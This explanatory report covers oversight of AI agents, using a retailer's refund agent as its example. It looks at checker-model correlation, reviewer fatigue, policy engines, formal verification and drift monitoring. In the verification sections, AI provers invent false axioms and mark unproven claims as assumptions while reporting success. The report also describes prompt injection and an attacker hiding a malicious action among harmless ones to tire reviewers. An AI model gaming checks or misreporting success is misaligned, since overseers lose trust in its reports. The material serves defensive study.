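A more accurate checker from the same model family may be a better choice than a weaker one from a different family, although the usual advice is to choose a different family. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models across families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong.

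They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The retailer could try this with "the parcel arrived late" and "the parcel arrived on time". The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim.

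A reviewer who relies on an AI system's account of a case can repeat its errors. Suppose the agent misreads 3 April as 4 March in a delivery record and writes a summary saying that the customer returned the lamp too late. A reviewer who reads only the summary will agree with the refusal, however careful she is. If she opens the delivery record, she has a chance of noticing the mistake. That takes longer and makes each check more expensive, but checking the summary alone may catch almost none of the errors that matter.

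### Limited attention

So far we have assumed a fixed catch rate. But if people become less careful as their workload grows, the catch rate falls as the gate sends them more cases, and an extra check can reduce the earlier gains. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for coding agents, which can delete files or release software.

Turan wrote 125 possible agent actions, chosen mainly to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder that a program can easily rebuild. Others hid a destructive command in encoded text. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The guard, the program that controls the gate, let an action run if its score was below a threshold and otherwise sent it to a person. The table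 gives the cost of each outcome.

| Correct label | Guard lets the action run | Guard sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and a reviewer who never tires, escalating almost everything minimized the total cost. To catch the dangerous actions, the guard also had to stop nearly all the safe ones. Turan acknowledges that the penalty of 50 is a choice and that a smaller one would change this result.

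Turan then made the reviewer tire, using this formula:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she exceeds her capacity. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she catches 60 percent of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

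Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that the guard allowed or the tired reviewer approved.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy escalated between 64 and 72 percent of the actions. Escalating more than that tired the reviewer, who then let through more danger than the extra reviews stopped. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In a separate simulation, this attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26 percent, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about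 100 harmless actions.

The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan says the result follows from it. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers, and the formula ignores breaks. It also optimistically assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect. The labels are uncertain too. Turan had three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) label the same actions as stand-ins for human raters. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The simulation is therefore a good argument that escalating everything can backfire, but 64 to 72 percent is not a suitable target for a real workplace.

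Each check costs the retailer $1.50 and also uses up some of the reviewer's attention. If her catch rate started at 90 percent and she tired as fast as Turan's, it would fall to the 80 percent break-even point only five cases past her capacity. When reviews are limited, the retailer should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving. At a 90 percent catch rate, checking a $900 television with a 0.5 percent chance of error saves about $4.05, while checking a $60 lamp with a 3 percent chance saves $1.62. Both savings exceed the cost of the check, but the television should come first.

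### What the formula leaves out

An average can understate the danger of a rare but very large loss. Suppose one refund in ten million triggers a fault that drains $2 million from the retailer's account. This adds only 20 cents to the expected loss on each refund. The formula treats the fault like 5,000 separate $400 mistakes, but the retailer can absorb those over several years and might not survive losing $2 million in an afternoon. The retailer also can't learn the fault's frequency from experience, because at 10,000 refunds a day it would occur about once in three years. A hard limit on total payments makes more sense here than a better estimate of the average.

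Ordinary error rates are uncertain as well. If the retailer audits 2,000 of the $400 refunds, which takes 100 hours, and finds ten errors, its best estimate is 0.5 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.92 percent, a range that includes the break-even rate of 0.44 percent. The gate loses about 74 cents a refund at the low end and saves about $1.71 at the high end, so the retailer has reason to keep it while the audit continues, provided the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors. The retailer can't learn her catch rate from the errors she reports, and has to test it by planting errors for her to find.

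Some losses have no reliable price. Deming wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness or the business lost through it. He thought cost-benefit analysis had important uses but also "serious limitations". He guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949 to decide whether to learn statistical quality control, they would have voted no or would still be studying the matter.

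The result of the formula also depends on whose losses it includes. When the agent wrongly refuses a $60 claim, the retailer keeps $60 that belongs to the customer. That mistake is a gain on the retailer's books, so a formula that includes only the retailer's losses would never justify checking a refusal. The retailer can correct this by counting the customer's $60 as a loss.

It is harder to do the same for a job applicant's right to fair treatment. The employer loses little by rejecting one good candidate among hundreds, and the candidate may never find out why. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. With the language models, about 20 percent received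 none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor matches, but the models tended to make mistakes about the same people. An employer that checks its rejections only when a mistake would cost the company money has little reason to look for applicants who were wrongly rejected.

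## Which decisions can formal verification settle?

Human review costs the retailer $1.50 per refund and still misses some errors. A fixed rule that a computer applies costs almost nothing per refund and stops every request that breaks it, so under the cost formula such a rule is nearly always worth having. However, someone has to define exactly what counts as an error. That is easy for a refund larger than the order price, but nobody knows how to do it for a customer who lies about a broken lamp.

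Organisations that run AI agents use formal verification to analyse the rules that limit what an agent may do and to prove that the ordinary software around the agent works as specified.

### Rules on what an agent may do

An AI agent can move money only by requesting that another program call a tool, such as the payment system, so an organisation can check each request before the tool runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how to do this with a policy engine, a program outside the AI model that compares each request with a set of rules. A customer might hide an instruction in her message that gets the model to request a $5,000 refund, but the policy engine would still apply the same rules to that request.

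AWS's engine uses rules written in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. Cedar blocks every request unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. In one of AWS's examples, the first rule permits refunds of less than $500 and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Here is how the two rules would treat four requests to the retailer.

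| Refund request | Does the permit rule apply? | Does the forbid rule apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for a lamp ordered 20 days ago | Yes | No | Allowed |
| $60 for a lamp ordered 100 days ago | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| $900 for a television ordered 20 days ago | No | No | Blocked |
| $500 for a camera ordered 20 days ago | No | No | Blocked |

The engine blocks the television refund only because no rule permits it, so the retailer would have to add a rule permitting large refunds that an employee has approved. The retailer meant to review only refunds above $500, but this rule also stops the camera refund, which is exactly $500.

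One design described earlier must run deny rules before allow rules. In Cedar, the order doesn't matter, which removes one way of getting the rules wrong.

The rules can still produce a wrong decision if they are given wrong facts. In AWS's example, the order date comes from the agent's request. If the agent misreads a March order as a May one, the engine compares the wrong date with the 90-day limit and allows the refund. Account details are safer because they can come from the customer's login, which the model cannot alter.

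### Checking the rules themselves

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so its rules are simple enough for software to turn each one into a mathematical formula and work out whether any possible request would satisfy it. This analysis counts as formal verification because the answer covers every request, including ones nobody thought to test.

AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds of up to $1,000 if the customer's tier is Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or". Since no customer has two tiers, the rule can never apply, and the analysis reports this before the rule goes live. Without the analysis, the retailer would probably find out when Gold customers complained. A rule that mistakenly applies to everyone is harder to notice because nobody complains. Another of AWS's rules permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, which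 means every order.

An edit can also permit more than its author realises. Suppose a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. An engineer changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, so the new rule is looser even though it looks stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule refused. The analysis compares the two versions and labels the new one "more permissive".

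The retailer could make the same mistake with the rule that covers the burned customer's kettle. Its allow rule lets the agent pay refunds of up to $500 unless the message mentions an injury. If someone changes the exception to "mentions an injury and asks for more than $100", the agent can refund $45 for the kettle and apologise without a lawyer seeing the case. The analysis would flag the edit, but an employee would still have to recognise it as a bad idea.

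### Rules over several steps

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so its decision cannot take into account that an agent has already made 40 payments this morning. AWS has extended it with a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier steps in the same session.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* illustrates these rules with an invented private bank whose agent trades for clients. The agent must look up the client's profile and then the portfolio before it can rebalance the client's investments. Trades in one session cannot total more than $60,000. After trades of $15,000 and $22,000, the engine would block a third trade of $30,000, because the total would reach $67,000. Any trade above $25,000 needs approval from a human adviser, and each approval covers a single trade.

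The engine can also require a value in a request to match the result of an earlier lookup. This would fix the retailer's problem with order dates, because the agent would have to submit the date the order system returned.

These rules are easy to get wrong, and some of those in AWS's post do not match their descriptions. According to the post, the agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but the printed rule does the reverse and permits trades unless the adviser has been in contact within the past 15 minutes. The printed spending cap adds up amounts attached to price lookups instead of trades. The approval rule does not check that the approval matches the amount of the trade, so approval for $30,000 would also cover a $50,000 trade. These are tutorial examples, and an engineer would probably notice the reversed rule on the first day of testing.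 But an analysis that looks for rules that are always true or impossible to satisfy would not flag any of the three.

AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for the same feature, has a better approval rule, which requires the approval to match both the stock and the number of shares. The retailer would likewise want approval of a $900 refund to apply to one order and one amount.

According to the documentation, the engine looks back over only one session and at most 24 hours, and a new session starts a new count. If each conversation is a session, a customer could get around a $1,000 cap per session by starting a new conversation for each claim. The retailer should therefore use the payment system to enforce its limit on each customer's total.

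### Proofs about software

The retailer also has to trust the payment system, which is ordinary code. Its specification requires that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. Suppose the code adds each new refund to the earlier ones and pays only if the total doesn't exceed the price.

The proof has two steps. Before the first refund, the total is zero, which is within the price. If the total is within the price before a refund, the code keeps it there afterwards. So no number of refunds can push the total above the price.

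The second step fails if the code can handle two requests at once. The code might read a total of zero for each of two requests for the same $60 lamp and let both through. A tester could easily miss this because it depends on split-second timing. But if the specification allows simultaneous requests, this flaw will stop anyone from completing the proof.

Writing proofs like this used to be so slow that few organisations could justify the work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day for each line of code.

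AI suits this work because its proofs can be checked, so nobody has to trust the AI. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to software testing because proofs were too hard to scale, points out that a proof is hard for a person to find but easy for a machine to check. A language model may propose many wrong proofs, but the checker will reject them. As long as the checker works, the model's mistakes waste time and money but cannot produce a false guarantee.

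### How far the cost has fallen

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system tested on curve25519-dalek, an encryption library that the messaging app Signal uses. In 11.4 hours, and for $466.99 in model fees, CryptoProver wrote the proofs and the intermediate specifications that connect them. The developers of an earlier proof had reported that it took three people five months of focused work.

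The two figures are not directly comparable, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. People gave CryptoProver a trusted library of mathematical facts and the contracts, which specify exactly what each public function must do. They also chose the order in which it worked on the parts. The researchers had tuned their system on this library, and the five months is calendar time, not hours worked. The saving is still probably large. For a second library, chacha20, people first wrote a formal version of the published standard, and the proofs then took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

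In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports a similar saving in human time. He supervised AI agents that wrote security software and proofs in Ada/SPARK, a programming language for high-reliability systems. The prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand.

That estimate depends on one comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on theirs, which gives the factor of 40. Including his time reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents lowers it to 20. Many of the proofs also establish fairly little. For FrodoKEM and the communication protocols, they rule out faults such as reading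 outside the available memory, but they do not show that the code computes the right answer.

The agents in both projects sometimes cheated. An early version of CryptoProver reported success on 97.1 percent of the library's proof obligations, but the researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. The checker accepts axioms without proof, and ten of the invented ones were false for some inputs. Five more proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions had prohibited both practices. Software enforced only the rule against changing the specification the agent was proving, and that rule held for all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions" and added automatic checks for the other rules.

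Philipp's agent marked some claims it could not prove as assumptions, then reported success. After he banned this, it began excluding code from the proof. He couldn't ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately belongs outside the proof. A person still had to check whether each exclusion was justified.

### What the proof of lean-zip left out

Verified software can still fail if the fault is outside what the proof covers. One example is lean-zip, a file-compression program. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, the result is identical to the original.

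The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent was given the code without its proofs or documentation, so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many odd or damaged inputs and check for crashes. More than 105 million runs over about 19 hours found no memory faults in the verified code. Such faults are a familiar problem in compression programs written in C and can let an attacker take over a computer.

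They did find a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount. If the program requests the largest number the computer can hold, the sum is too large to store and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault.

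The second bug was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code reads a file's stated size and tries to reserve that much memory. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several billion gigabytes crashed the program.

The post's title is a little unfair, because neither bug contradicts a theorem. But a user who hears that a program is "proved correct" probably expects it to handle a bad file safely. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers files that lean-zip made itself, not the kind an attacker would send.

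The results still favour verification. The proofs and the Lean language held up under heavy attack, and the failures were in code that the proofs didn't cover. For the retailer, a proof about the payment code doesn't cover the database it reads or the program that connects it to the bank, which would need separate verification.

### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 someone got an invalid proof past Lean's proof checker. Kleppmann had written in December 2025 that this was "virtually impossible" because a proof checker is so small and so well verified itself.

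On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, skipped a check on one part of certain unusual definitions. Anyone who exploited the gap could prove any statement, including false ones. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

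The false proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which another programmer had written independently. Nanoda lacked Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had Lean's bug because it copied Lean's design for handling these definitions.

An honest mistake would be very unlikely to produce a proof like Kumar's. In ordinary use of Lean, another part of the system catches the bad definition before it can reach the bug. The bug matters more when someone is trying to get a proof accepted by any means, and the early CryptoProver runs show that AI agents sometimes do this. Lean's developers (2026) recommend that anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs also use an up-to-date version of the outside checker.

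It also helps to check which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The false proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and the compiled version of one function. The kernel was not at fault this time. Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that it relied on the compiler, so a reader who checked the list would have had good reason to be suspicious.

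### Who checks the specification?

For most organisations, a mistaken specification is a far more likely problem than a faulty checker. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects programmers to stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code a compiler produces. But someone would still have to review the specification, because the checker can't determine whether it describes what people wanted.

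*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

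The retailer's specification has the same gap. A payment program that never pays anyone would satisfy it, because it would never pay out more than the price paid or use the wrong card.

In Philipp's project, ordinary testing, which proof is sometimes supposed to replace, caught two errors that the proofs had missed. In software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification mentioned the order. The error appeared when the software tried to exchange its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used program. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoder that was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded again, and standard test cases exposed the error.

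Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to the specification, but he argues that writing one is much easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but if proof is to replace code review, it is better to compare reading the specification with reading the code. Two lines about refund totals are much easier to review than 500 lines of payment code. The advantage is smaller for a communication protocol, whose specification may run to many pages. Kleppmann's argument therefore works best for software that does something complicated but has a short specification, such as sorting, compression or much of cryptography.

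### How well AI writes specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI can also write the specification, using 581 programming-contest problems. It ran each specification against real test cases, including ones that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model wrote a faithful specification for 77.8 percent of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51 to 58 percent.

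Models often failed to write a correct specification even when they could write the program. On 187 problems for which one model had written a wrong specification, the same model solved 153 when asked for ordinary code. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones. Labs have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date, but the gap between writing code and specifying it may last longer.

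The retailer might also give the AI its existing payment code and ask for a specification that matches company policy. If the code has a bug, the AI may copy the bug into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 903 faulty programs. They gave each program to three models, with a description of what it should do, but did not mention that the program was wrong. Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be higher, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify many of the more complex specifications.

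The most dangerous result is a specification that lets the faulty program pass, because the user then receives a proof that the wrong program is right. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, wrote 727 usable specifications, and 33 of them let the faulty program pass. In 27 of those 33, or less than 4 percent of the usable specifications, the model had described what the faulty program did instead of what it should have done.

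Specifications in carefully built, published test sets also contain errors. In *VeriContest* (2026), reviewers found that 132 of the 1,006 specifications, or 13 percent, needed correction. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports confirmed errors in 22 of its 300 reference problems. A human reviewer found 21 of them, and an attempted proof exposed the other.

Some mistakes in a specification result in a proof that doesn't cover any real cases. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification that classified every test output correctly but excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. The retailer would have the same problem if its specification covered only refunds of less than zero dollars. Any payment code would pass, because the specification would set no requirements for real refunds.

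One promising remedy is to translate the specification back into plain English. In the method Amster and colleagues tested, one model describes what the specification guarantees without seeing the original request, so the request can't bias the description. A second model then compares the description with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation described removing the last.

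The method raised average accuracy on correct and faulty specifications from 80–84 percent to 88–93 percent, depending on the formal language. The benefit nearly disappeared when the second model was the strongest one tested and was also shown the specification. But a plain-English version also helps people. The retailer's finance director cannot read Lean, but if she reads "refunds never total more than the price of the goods", she may ask what happens to the delivery charge. She should read it before the code goes live, when a mistake is easier to correct.

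### Which decisions fit

Formal verification can settle a decision if people can state the correct outcome exactly and the computer has the facts to check it. Access permissions and spending limits usually meet both conditions. So do many protocols and much of cryptography, where a published standard defines the correct behaviour, although someone has to turn the standard into a formal specification. Most decisions that need judgement fail at least one condition, but a proof can often cover part of them.

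| Area | What a proof can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Whether the total stays within the price paid | Whether the lamp was broken |
| Access to medical records | Whether only staff assigned to a patient can open the file | Whether a nurse had a good reason to open it |
| Encryption | Whether the code computes what the standard requires | Whether an attacker can learn the key from how long the code takes |
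| Medical scans | Whether the software attaches each report to the right patient's record | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Hiring | Whether the ranking program ever receives an applicant's date of birth | Whether the ranking is fair |

In the refund case, the computer has no record of whether the customer dropped the lamp. She knows, but the retailer has only her message and a photograph. An engineer could prove that the software enforces a rule requiring a photograph with every claim, but the customer could still photograph a lamp she broke herself.

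In diagnosis, the computer has the whole scan, but nobody can write an exact rule for which shadows are tumours. If someone could, a program could apply it directly. In hiring, people disagree about what makes a ranking fair. Withholding the date of birth does not settle the matter, because an applicant's graduation year reveals their approximate age.

Suppose 30 of the refund agent's 200 daily errors break a rule that the retailer can check against its own records, such as the 90-day limit. With correct rules and records, the policy engine would stop all 30 at almost no cost. It would miss the other 170, because in those the agent refuses a valid claim or pays an invalid one while staying within every limit the retailer has set.

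## What can statistical monitoring catch, and how late?

Each of the 170 daily errors that the policy engine misses looks acceptable on its own. Statistical monitoring can't identify individual errors either, but it can show that the agent now gets more claims wrong than it did last month. How much that helps depends on how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm.

### What to monitor

The retailer can monitor inputs (what customers write and send), outputs (what the agent decides), overrides (how often employees change a decision) and outcomes (whether the decision turned out to be right). Only outcomes measure errors directly, and they are usually the slowest and most expensive to collect.

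Inputs can change without causing more errors. Every January, customers return unwanted presents and claims for toys triple. If the agent handles toys as accurately as lamps, its error rate stays the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that many methods for detecting such shifts raise false alarms when the change is harmless.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives examples of three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, as when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones. In label shift, one answer becomes more common, such as the diagnosis of a disease during an outbreak. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example because new guidelines classify a patient differently.

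Concept shift is the dangerous kind for the retailer. Suppose a free app starts producing convincing photographs of cracked lamps. The messages and pictures look the same as before, and the agent approves the same share of claims, but fewer of them are true.

The agent can also change when its supplier updates the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5 percent of the time. The retailer could check for such changes by running the agent every night on the same 200 old claims with known answers. This would expose a bad update within a day or so, but it would not detect the photograph app, because the old claims contain none of its pictures.

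Override rates are hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on chest X-ray software at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's findings over ten sessions. Agreement with the software held steady at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70 percent to about 83 percent, as estimated by the researchers' model. The researchers had no independent diagnoses for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the readers had learned to trust a reliable tool or had stopped checking it.

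### The cumulative sum chart

Suppose the agent has improved and now gets 0.5 percent of its decisions wrong, or 50 a day. An update then raises the error rate to 2 percent, or 200 a day. The retailer audits 1 percent of decisions, so the errors its auditor finds rise from one every two days to about two a day.

Two errors in one day are weak evidence of a bad update, because even at the old error rate the auditor would find two or more on about one day in eleven. If the retailer waited for a day with four errors, it would have a false alarm only about once in 600 days, but it would take a week on average to notice the bad update.

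A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does better by combining the evidence from several days. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. The version for decisions that are either right or wrong, which *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) sets out, uses this formula:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − k).

Here x is 1 if the audited decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The allowance k lies between the normal error rate, p₀, and the raised rate that the retailer wants to detect, p₁:

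k = ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)] ÷ ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

For rates of 0.5 and 2 percent, k is 0.0152 ÷ 1.4015, or about 0.0108. That is roughly 1 for every 100 decisions, so the retailer can update the chart once a day by adding the errors found and subtracting 1. In the example below, the bad update arrives on Wednesday night and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 4.

| Day | Errors in 100 audited decisions | Total |
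|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 3 | 2 |
| Friday | 1 | 2 |
| Saturday | 2 | 3 |
| Sunday | 2 | 4 (alarm) |

Tuesday's two errors have no lasting effect because Wednesday brings the total back to zero. The total never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't offset a later bad one.

A higher control limit, the level that triggers an alarm, causes fewer false alarms but delays real ones. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* suggests simulating many runs of a process that hasn't changed, recording the highest total in each, and choosing a limit that only an acceptable share of the runs exceed.

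With a limit of 4, the retailer's chart gives a false alarm about once in 650 days and detects the rise to 2 percent after about 4.5 days on average. Waiting for a day with four errors gives roughly as many false alarms, but the warning comes two and a half days later. Even with the chart, the agent makes about 900 wrong decisions before the alarm, 675 more than usual.

### How the delay depends on the sample

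The chart needs about 450 audited decisions to detect this change, however long they take to collect. Doubling the sample therefore halves the delay, but it also makes false alarms more frequent. The table uses the same limit and assumes each audit takes three minutes.

| Share audited | Hours of auditing a day | Average days to the alarm | Wrong decisions by then | Average time between false alarms |
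|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 45 | 9,000 | 18 years |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 9 | 1,800 | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 5 | 4.5 | 900 | 21 months |
| 5% | 25 | 0.9 | 180 | 4 months |

If a bad update arrives every six months, raising the audit rate from 0.1 to 1 percent costs about $25,000 in auditors' time over that period, at $30 an hour. The earlier alarm prevents about 6,100 of the wrong decisions the update would cause, saving roughly $365,000 at $60 each. Raising the rate from 1 to 5 percent costs another $109,000 and prevents only about $32,000 more in mistakes.

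These delays assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only half, because convincing false claims look honest, the same chart takes about 24 days. A chart tuned to the lower error rates she reports would be faster, but the retailer would first have to find out what share of errors she misses.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the update affects only claims written in Portuguese, which arrive at 100 a day, and the agent now gets about 30 percent of them wrong. The overall error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The general audit finds less than one error a day, so the chart keeps falling back to zero and the alarm takes about eight weeks on average. Auditing just ten Portuguese claims a day would find about three errors a day. A separate chart for each language and product would catch more of these problems, but every extra chart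 can raise false alarms.

Monitoring therefore suits decisions that are made often enough to reveal a change quickly and that the organisation can correct afterwards. When the alarm goes off, the retailer can search the past week's refusals and pay the customers it wrongly turned away, but it has probably lost the money it paid out by mistake.

Statistical monitoring can't catch rare disasters before they happen. If a fault drains $2 million once in ten million refunds, the first evidence of it is the loss. Injury complaints are also too rare to sample. The retailer receives three a month, and a 1 percent sample would include one about every three years, so the retailer has to check them all.

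### Why looking every day causes false alarms

Many statistical tests assume that someone collects a fixed amount of data and looks once. People commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the retailer runs such a test every morning on the previous day's decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51 percent within two weeks and 79 percent within 30 days, even if the agent hasn't changed.

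Retesting all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Anyone who keeps checking it as data comes in is certain to see a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing has changed (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

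The control limit of a CUSUM chart determines how often false alarms happen, but here too the chance of at least one approaches 100 percent as the chart runs on. Running many charts makes false alarms more likely. Luis and colleagues ran separate charts for each kind of finding and each direction of change, with about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each. They acknowledge that some of the four drift signals they found may be due to chance.

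Anytime-valid tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how often someone checks the data. Zhou and colleagues describe them as betting. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is still 0.5 percent.

After each audited decision, it multiplies its money by the probability of that result at an error rate of 2 percent, divided by the probability at 0.5 percent. An error multiplies the money by 4 (0.02 ÷ 0.005), and a correct decision multiplies it by about 0.985 (0.98 ÷ 0.995). If the error rate really is 0.5 percent, the bet is fair:

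0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 = 1.

If the bet is fair, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The retailer can therefore check the total after every decision, raise the alarm at $20, and have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test. A day with two errors in 100 decisions multiplies its money by about 3.6, so the total would pass $20 on the third such day.

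This simple version is slow to detect a change that comes late. If the agent works normally for a month before the bad update, the $1 typically shrinks to about two billionths of a cent, and then takes about three weeks to grow to $20. More practical versions split the stake among many possible starting dates, so some of the money is left when the change comes. The CUSUM chart avoids the problem by restarting from zero, which is why it can't offer the lifetime guarantee.

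### When the truth comes late or never

In the cases so far, the auditor knew the right answer on the day of the decision. But a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may learn about a missed cancer only when the patient returns with symptoms.

One solution is to count only the failures that happen before a deadline. The CUSUM chart in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) counts a patient as a failure if something goes wrong within a fixed number of days. A lender could likewise count defaults within 12 months. But if its model gets worse in January, the complete results for January's loans arrive the following January, after the lender has made another year of loans. A chart that uses the time until default can shorten the wait by including early defaults as soon as they happen.

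Some outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and an employer doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the model wrongly rejects good applicants, the lender's repayment records may still look excellent, because they cover only the people it accepted.

A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject to see how many repay, but this costs money because many of them probably won't. A hospital could have a second reader check a random share of the scans its software has cleared. This costs less than an unpaid loan, but the second reader can also miss a tumour.

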